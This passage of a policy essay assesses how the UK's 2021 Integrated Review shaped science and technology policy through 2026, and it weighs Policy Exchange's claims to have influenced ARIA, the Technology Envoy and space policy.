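The government said that the force would obey British and international law, including the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It called British operations "responsible, targeted and proportionate", in contrast to those of some adversaries. These laws do limit the force, but readers of the Review cannot tell how tightly. Parliament passed both acts before the force existed, and the government did not explain who approves an operation, how it judges proportionality or what it would refuse to do. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it leaves readers relying largely on the government's assurance that its operations are responsible.

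### An ill-defined aim

The superpower aim met more resistance than the cyber policy did. George Freeman, then science minister, gave a parliamentary committee a detailed breakdown of the phrase, whose meaning had until then been "somewhat unclear", according to Research Professional News' *Minister explains what government means*. A House of Lords inquiry that ran from February to July 2022 was harsher. The Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Unfocused science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan* (2022) reports its conclusion that the slogan had "no credible definition or underpinning".

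The peers supported the ambition and the extra money but objected that the government had many strategies, few measurable goals and no implementation plan. It had created a cabinet committee called the National Science and Technology Council and an Office for Science and Technology Strategy to make the choices that the own-collaborate-access framework required. An official from the office told Parliament that the office's job was to identify the outcomes Britain wanted from science and the critical technologies it would need. The peers feared that without clearer remits the two bodies would add another layer of bureaucracy. They also thought that cuts to overseas aid and absence from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, had damaged Britain's reputation as a partner. In the Review, the government had counted on Horizon Europe to keep British and European scientists working together.

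The UK government's formal reply, *Government response to “Science and technology superpower”* (2023), came seven months later. By then Rishi Sunak had created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which gave science its own seat in cabinet, as the peers had wanted. Research Professional News' *UK government insists it is committed to international R&D amid ODA cuts* reported that ministers "absolutely" recognised the value of working with other countries. They turned down a proposal to let foreign scientists pay their health charges in yearly instalments, saying it would be too much work for the Home Office and the NHS.

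The new department also published a Science and Technology Framework. DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2024) later described it as the plan for becoming a superpower. The framework's priorities were AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors, telecoms, life sciences, space and green technology. In a June 2023 debate on the report, recorded in Hansard (2023), Baroness Brown, who had chaired the inquiry, called this a "slightly odd mixture" of technologies and whole industries. She accepted that the framework answered part of the criticism, but thought Britain might be spreading its resources too thinly. The government had found £1 billion for semiconductors, while the United States was spending about $52 billion and the EU planned €43 billion. Lord Winston, a fertility scientist on the committee, thought the word "superpower" had been "disastrous" because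 it made Britain look boastful without evidence.

Kieron Flanagan, Andrew James and Edmond Smith objected to the reasoning behind the aim in RUSI's *Can the UK be a ‘Science and Technology Superpower’?*, arguing that British policy rested on three mistakes: expecting growth mainly from commercialising university research, assuming that the country which makes a discovery normally profits from it, and treating other countries' progress as Britain's loss. In their view, new technologies usually emerge in several places at once, and a country does research partly so that it can use what others discover.

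This is a good answer to the problem, raised in the Review, of British ideas maturing abroad. It is a weaker answer to the risk of dependence, because a country able to use a foreign technology still needs permission to do so. In including the access route in own-collaborate-access, the government already assumed that Britain would draw on foreign inventions, so it was not quite as committed to a zero-sum race as its slogan suggests.

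### Results up to 2026

Britain has met its target of spending 2.4% of GDP on research, but mostly because the Office for National Statistics changed the way it counted. It had been missing a lot of research by small companies, and correcting this raised its estimate from 1.7% of GDP to 2.4%, years before the deadline. Ministers told the Lords that they had reached the target and that a stronger baseline did not weaken the case for further growth. On the old figures, the target called for research spending to rise by about two-fifths as a share of GDP, and the government has not achieved that increase. The same rise from the new starting point would take Britain to roughly 3.4%.

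Sunak's government kept the aim of making Britain a science superpower in the Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023, though science moved from the first of four objectives to the last of four "pillars". According to DSIT's *Landscape Review Response*, Sunak had created the department to cement Britain's superpower status by 2030. Britain rejoined Horizon Europe in January 2024.

The largest change was in AI. In the Refresh, ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. By November 2023, less than three years after the Review, it had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, a hazard the Review had left out. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. The institute's work may be the nearest Britain has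 come to a leading edge in AI policy. It fits the "collaborate" route well, since Britain contributes expertise in testing while American companies own most of the models.

Assessments of Britain's technological independence are gloomier. The University of Cambridge's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* asks whether £2 billion of public investment, new AI Growth Zones and a technology partnership with the United States will give Britain sovereignty or leave it in "managed dependence". It blames the way government buys AI, because public services tend to choose established technology companies and British AI firms therefore lack the large early customers they need to grow. The UK Parliament report *Bleeding to death* calls the position of science-based growth an "emergency".

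In July 2026, with Andy Burnham almost certain to succeed Starmer as prime minister, Chatham House's *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science* argued that Britain had plenty of ambition but had never stuck to its priorities. It advised Burnham to concentrate on technologies that would give Britain leverage, rather than try to match American or Chinese spending or aim for self-sufficiency. It also called for a permanent government team to scan for emerging technologies, modelled on the National Security Technology and Innovation Exchange, which it noted was now defunct. In the Review, the Johnson government had presented the exchange as a way to coordinate work on security technology and had promised new horizon-scanning capabilities.

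The next day Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, presented its report on science diplomacy to MPs. In the transcript, Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026), she called own-collaborate-access a useful foundation but said the government applied it at too high a level to guide decisions. She said ministers had also failed to define "sovereignty", so companies could not tell which technologies the state wanted to buy from British suppliers. Onwurah was encouraged that the technology secretary had just told the committee she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing capacity, and asked for more clarity of that kind.

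Onwurah's main evidence of the danger was an American decision to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful AI models, which she said proved there was a "kill switch". The Review's test for unacceptable dependence had covered only "non-allied" suppliers, so planners applying it in 2021 would have checked for Chinese equipment but had no reason to worry about American models.

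## How much of the technology agenda came from Policy Exchange

People can reach the same idea independently, so a similarity between a think tank's paper and a government document proves little. A claim of influence is stronger if the think tank published the idea before the government adopted it, the idea was specific enough that a match is unlikely to be chance, someone could have brought it into government, and no other source explains the policy as well. Policy Exchange was well connected in government, with Bew as foreign policy adviser and its former employee Munira Mirza running the policy unit. But those connections show only that its ideas could have reached ministers, so most of the argument is about who published first and whether ministers had a likelier source.

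### Policy Exchange's own account

Most of the claims come from Policy Exchange's response, published on 22 March 2021 and subtitled "Policy Exchange's Reflections". Its staff went through the Review subject by subject and matched passages to the think tank's own work. At the end they listed 25 publications, four of them twice, on subjects including farming, policing, green finance and diseases that jump from animals to people.

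The Review and Policy Exchange's publications both cover most of what government does, so some matches were inevitable. The think tank's staff had no reason to list the recommendations that ministers had ignored, or to ask who else had made the successful ones. They also dated two of their own technology papers a year too early, and both errors make Policy Exchange look ahead of the government when it was behind. These were probably slips, since the staff had less than a week to respond to a 114-page document, but they undermine any claim that those papers came first.

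### AI and strategic advantage

Policy Exchange's broadest claim is that it had set out the Review's core idea about technology, including "the precise argument", in 2018. It quotes *A Question of Power*, in which Elefteriu argued for an office of net assessment. Elefteriu wanted "new discussions" about how Britain could quickly use emerging technologies, above all cyber and AI combined with advanced robotics, to gain a strategic advantage and fill gaps in its capabilities. The example was military mass, roughly the number of people and weapons a country can field. Elefteriu thought it was too simple to cite mass as a reason to keep the forces at a certain size, as people often do, when armies were moving towards formations that mixed robots with humans.

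The passage came out more than two years before the Review and shares some of its vocabulary. But Elefteriu was writing about how to fight, and the passage doesn't cover the funding, visas and investment that take up much of the Review's plan. It also asks for discussion rather than arguing that Britain should put science first.

The idea was not new in defence circles either. Six months earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) had said that robotics and AI could change war as much as radio, aircraft or nuclear weapons had. The first advantage it listed was more "physical mass" without a matching increase in human combatants, which is more or less Elefteriu's point. It also said that the United States, China and Russia had all declared strategies for gaining an advantage this way. In February 2018 a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics had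 also urged Western militaries to adopt AI and autonomous machines (LSE, *The military must transform for the digital age*, 2018).

The officials' reasoning was also closer to the Review's than Elefteriu's was. They observed that technology companies were outspending governments on AI and that every country was short of skilled people, and suggested that early investment in education might become a lasting source of both "economic and military advantage". This linked prosperity to security, as the government did in 2021. The ministry's 2018 document is a better candidate than Elefteriu's for the source of the Review's thinking on AI. Elefteriu probably helped to spread the idea among politicians, who are more likely to read a think tank report than a military concept note.

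### ARIA

Policy Exchange wrote that its work on ARPA "has now become the Government's new ARIA". The United States created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to prevent further technological surprises. The agency, which later became DARPA, funded research that led to the internet.

*Visions of ARPA* (Mansfield, Owen and Schneider, 2020) is a collection of essays by scientists, university leaders and former ministers. Policy Exchange's response dates it to 2019, but it was published on 28 January 2020. The government had already promised a British ARPA in the Queen's Speech of October 2019. In November the Conservatives pledged £800 million for it, to support "leadership in artificial intelligence and data" among other things, and included the agency in their manifesto. Mansfield and Owen, who edited the essays, set out this sequence themselves and began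 their summary with the manifesto commitment. Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote one of the essays, described the collection in Soft Machines' *UK ARPA* as a response to that commitment. Policy Exchange also cites a speech on American defence research by its visiting scholar William Schneider, published two days after the essays as *DARPA and the American Approach* (Schneider, 2020).

Dominic Cummings is a much better explanation for the technology agenda than Policy Exchange. He called for "a civilian version of Darpa" in a December 2014 post, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Cummings ‘winning battle’ for new Arpa to be outside UKRI*. Civil Service World's *Government must 'embrace failure' with high-risk research agency, think tank says* gives his reported WhatsApp status as "Get Brexit done, then Arpa".

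The day after the Review came out, Cummings told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee how the agency had become government policy (*A new UK research funding agency*, 2021). He said Johnson visited him on the Sunday before becoming prime minister and asked him to come to Downing Street. Cummings set four conditions: that Johnson was serious about Brexit, that he would double the science budget, that he would create "some ARPA-like entity" and that he would support an overhaul of Whitehall. Johnson said "Deal". Nobody else was in the room, and Cummings may have exaggerated his role, but the public record fits his account, since the agency was in the Queen's Speech within three months. Cummings had a better case for credit than Policy Exchange but claimed less, telling the committee that the agency was "not in any way my idea" because leading scientists had been recommending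 something like it for decades.

The essays could still have influenced the design. Mansfield and Owen wanted an agency with no laboratories of its own, working on technologies 10 to 15 years from use. They wanted project managers to need to convince only two people before spending money, and thought the agency was being too cautious if more than half its projects fully succeeded. Most of this describes DARPA, the American original, so anyone copying that agency would have arrived at much of it.

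Their proposals for political control are a more useful test, because Cummings disagreed with them. Mansfield and Owen wanted the science minister to give the agency two to four missions and review them every five years. Cummings wanted ministers to have no part in its spending decisions. The government's Bill gave ministers more power than he liked, but it contained no overall mission, as the Labour MP Graham Stringer complained at the same hearing. The most disputed question was whether the agency should be part of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. The essayists disagreed about this and the editors took no side. The government kept the agency outside UK Research and Innovation, as Cummings had wanted.

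There is one small sign that people working on the agency's design read the essays. *ARPA as a ‘Public Sector, New Technology Venture Fund’* (McKernan, 2021), a set of slides from January 2021, acknowledged the collection alongside the Commons committee's inquiry. The contributors were also well placed, and included Jo Johnson, a former science minister and the prime minister's brother, and Baroness Brown, who later chaired the Lords inquiry into the superpower aim. Policy Exchange probably improved the debate about how to run the agency, but it did not give the government the idea.

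### The Technology Envoy

The Review includes a Technology Envoy to the United States, whose job is to strengthen Britain's relationships in Silicon Valley. Policy Exchange called this "one of the specific recommendations" of a February 2020 paper on British diplomacy in Washington. If that is accurate, it would be the think tank's best claim to have influenced the technology agenda, because the post is so specific and the paper would have come out a year before the Review.

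The description is wrong because the government filled the post two months before *A “Washington Strategy” for British Diplomacy* (Judah, 2021) was published on 1 February 2021. The government appointed Joe White, an entrepreneur and investor, on 4 December 2020 to a combined role as envoy and head of the San Francisco consulate (UK government, *Joe White appointed HM Consul-General, San Francisco*).

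Judah did not recommend an envoy either. The paper contains more than twenty proposals, including extra embassy staff to deal with Congress, more diplomats in state capitals and five times as many Marshall Scholarships. The closest to an envoy is a "Royal Technology Trust of America", a think tank based in San Francisco that would connect Silicon Valley to policy debates in Washington. Judah listed the San Francisco consulate in a footnote but did not mention its new role. He had been interviewing people since July 2020 and thanked the Washington embassy for its help, so the idea of an envoy may have come up in conversation. If so, the diplomats could just as easily have raised it.

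The idea of a digital ambassador was already several years old. Denmark announced one to the technology companies in early 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’*). Within weeks, *Denmark's digital ambassador* (2017), a post on The Knowledge Exchange's British policy blog, advised Britain to watch how the role developed and suggested it might be worth exploring. Labour went further in a leaked draft of its manifesto for that year's election, promising a "digital ambassador" to attract investment and help start-ups grow, according to UKAuthority's *Two decades after the party promised an e-envoy, the role is back*. The Foreign Office therefore had a foreign example and a domestic proposal to draw on, and neither the dates nor the content support Policy Exchange's claim.

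### Space

Policy Exchange has a stronger claim to influence on space policy. It set up a Space Policy Unit in 2019, before Johnson took office, to persuade the government that space mattered to national power. That year it also published a set of space policies for the next prime minister. When Johnson gave his first Downing Street speech in July, Policy Exchange pointed out that his words on satellites mirrored its call for a British-led system for navigation, timing and observing the Earth.

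In the Review, the government promised to develop a space industry under British control, improve the sector's access to finance and bring civil and military work closer together. Policy Exchange had argued for all three. It counted more than 70 mentions of space in the Review and declared "Mission accomplished".

The government also had its own reasons to care about space. Brexit had cost Britain its full role in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and Policy Exchange accepts that this had started to put space on the agenda before its unit existed. In April 2017 the business secretary, Greg Clark, had made satellites and space technology one of six priorities for a new research fund. The October 2019 Queen's Speech promised a national space strategy. Still, the specialist unit spent two years pressing the same detailed proposals on a receptive government and probably had some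 effect, perhaps more on how prominent space became than on the decision to include it.

### What Policy Exchange does not claim

Policy Exchange did not claim credit for four of the most important items in the Review's technology agenda: the science superpower aim, the 2.4% research target, the own-collaborate-access framework and the National Cyber Force. Its staff readily claimed credit elsewhere, citing precedents in their own work for the reform of Companies House and even for the government's use of the word "Islamist". They would surely have mentioned a link to the science superpower aim if they had seen a plausible one. They did note that the Review's section on science partnerships built on the government's own research and development roadmap of July 2020.

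The phrase "science superpower" came from Johnson's circle. His office was already using it in August 2019, when it announced a faster visa route for scientists. Cummings, then Johnson's most senior adviser, may not have coined the phrase, but he shared the ambition. That October Steve Hsu, a physicist and friend of Cummings, told Times Higher Education (2019) that "Dom's dream" was for Britain to become a global leader in science and "the Silicon Valley of Europe". Bew had also arrived in Downing Street by then, so the date alone does not rule him out, but his published work and Lord Ricketts's judgement both make him an unlikely author of the phrase.

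Theresa May's ministers adopted the 2.4% target in their 2017 industrial strategy, and the Conservatives called it "our target" in their 2019 manifesto. Johnson's ministers inherited it, put more public money behind it and repeated it in the Review.

The origin of the own-collaborate-access framework is harder to trace. Sir Patrick Vallance and Lord Browne's endorsement shows that the government's science advisers liked the framework, but it doesn't show that they devised it. Part of the reasoning was already familiar in Whitehall. May's ministers had chosen the six priorities for their research fund by looking for fields where Britain had world-leading research, companies ready to use it and a large or growing world market. The Review's tests of benefit and of Britain's ability to lead are similar. The framework added a view on what to do about all other fields, and a concern about dependence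 on unfriendly suppliers.

Policy Exchange did share that concern. Its space specialists had warned that relying on foreign-owned companies for critical skills would settle some strategic questions before ministers had discussed them. This is a good argument for owning a technology, but it is no guide to when Britain should collaborate or buy instead. The Review's approach to that choice most likely came from the officials and advisers who worked on its science strand, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

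The National Cyber Force came from the security agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Policy Exchange listed its creation among the Review's "headline promises", but the government had already acknowledged its existence in 2020, according to RUSI's *Reflecting on Cyber Power*. The expertise was also inside government. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes Britain's cyber intelligence as centred on GCHQ. Elefteriu's 2018 passage mentions cyber but proposes no organisation like the National Cyber Force.

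### Bew, his colleagues and the rest of the think tank

Bew's own writing contributes almost nothing to the technology claims, although he is the best-known link between Policy Exchange and the Review. Policy Exchange's response cites his *Making Global Britain Work* on international order and preventing atrocities, but never on science, AI or cyber.

Bew's colleagues on the Britain in the World project wrote a little more about technology than he did. Elefteriu wrote the passage on AI while Bew was in charge, and Clark published the argument about control of technology in July 2019, the month Bew left. Bew presumably knew both papers, so he could have taken their arguments to No 10, but neither paper contains a programme for science.

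The Washington paper and the essays on ARPA appeared after Bew had left. Mansfield ran Policy Exchange's work on education and science, and Owen its work on industrial policy, so the essays did not come from the foreign policy project. The space unit is a less clear case, because it started around the time Bew left and Elefteriu directed the think tank's work on both space and strategy. Bew may well have kept reading his former colleagues' work, but only as one adviser among many readers.

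### The arguments for and against influence

The best argument for Policy Exchange's influence on the technology agenda rests on its broader work on strategy rather than its technology papers. May's government had treated research mainly as a matter of industrial strategy. Johnson's put it at the front of a strategy for security and foreign policy, and judged technologies partly by which countries supplied them. Bew and his colleagues had spent years arguing that Britain was in a long contest in which every source of national power counted. Anyone who believed that would want science in the security strategy. Policy Exchange can fairly say that it helped make the case for this change, even if it supplied few of the policies.

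Policy Exchange has a better case for having influenced the Review on undersea cables than on ARIA or the envoy. In 2017 it published a paper on the cables, which carry internet traffic, by Rishi Sunak, then a backbench MP. His first recommendation was that the next defence review should deal with threats to them. The proposal was early and specific, and Sunak was chancellor by March 2021, when the government promised in the Review to invest in protecting the cables. But the proposal was about protecting infrastructure and has little to do with becoming a science superpower.

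Press coverage supports the claim less than it seems to. In *Global Britain sets new foreign policy frontiers*, an article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, McElroy reported that Policy Exchange research had "presaged" some of the thinking in the Review. But the article identifies no technology policy that the think tank had anticipated, and the expert it quotes, Elefteriu, was by then Policy Exchange's director of research.

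However, ministers and think tank writers were drawing on the same sources. DARPA was famous, Denmark's ambassador had been in the news, and military planners in several countries were writing about AI. People copying the same American agency would produce similar proposals even if they had no contact with each other. In most of these cases, the government had also acted, or at least publicly promised to, before Policy Exchange published.

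The think tank's supporters also have to explain why ministers would have needed Bew's former colleagues to interest them in science when Cummings had made science a condition of taking his job. He worked in No 10 for most of the time officials were preparing the Review. When MPs asked him in March 2021 what ARIA should be for, he said it should speed up scientific discovery and "seek strategic advantage in some fields of science and technology", which is very close to the wording of the Review's first objective. The government had published the Review the day before, so he may have borrowed from it, but he had been calling for a British DARPA since 2014.
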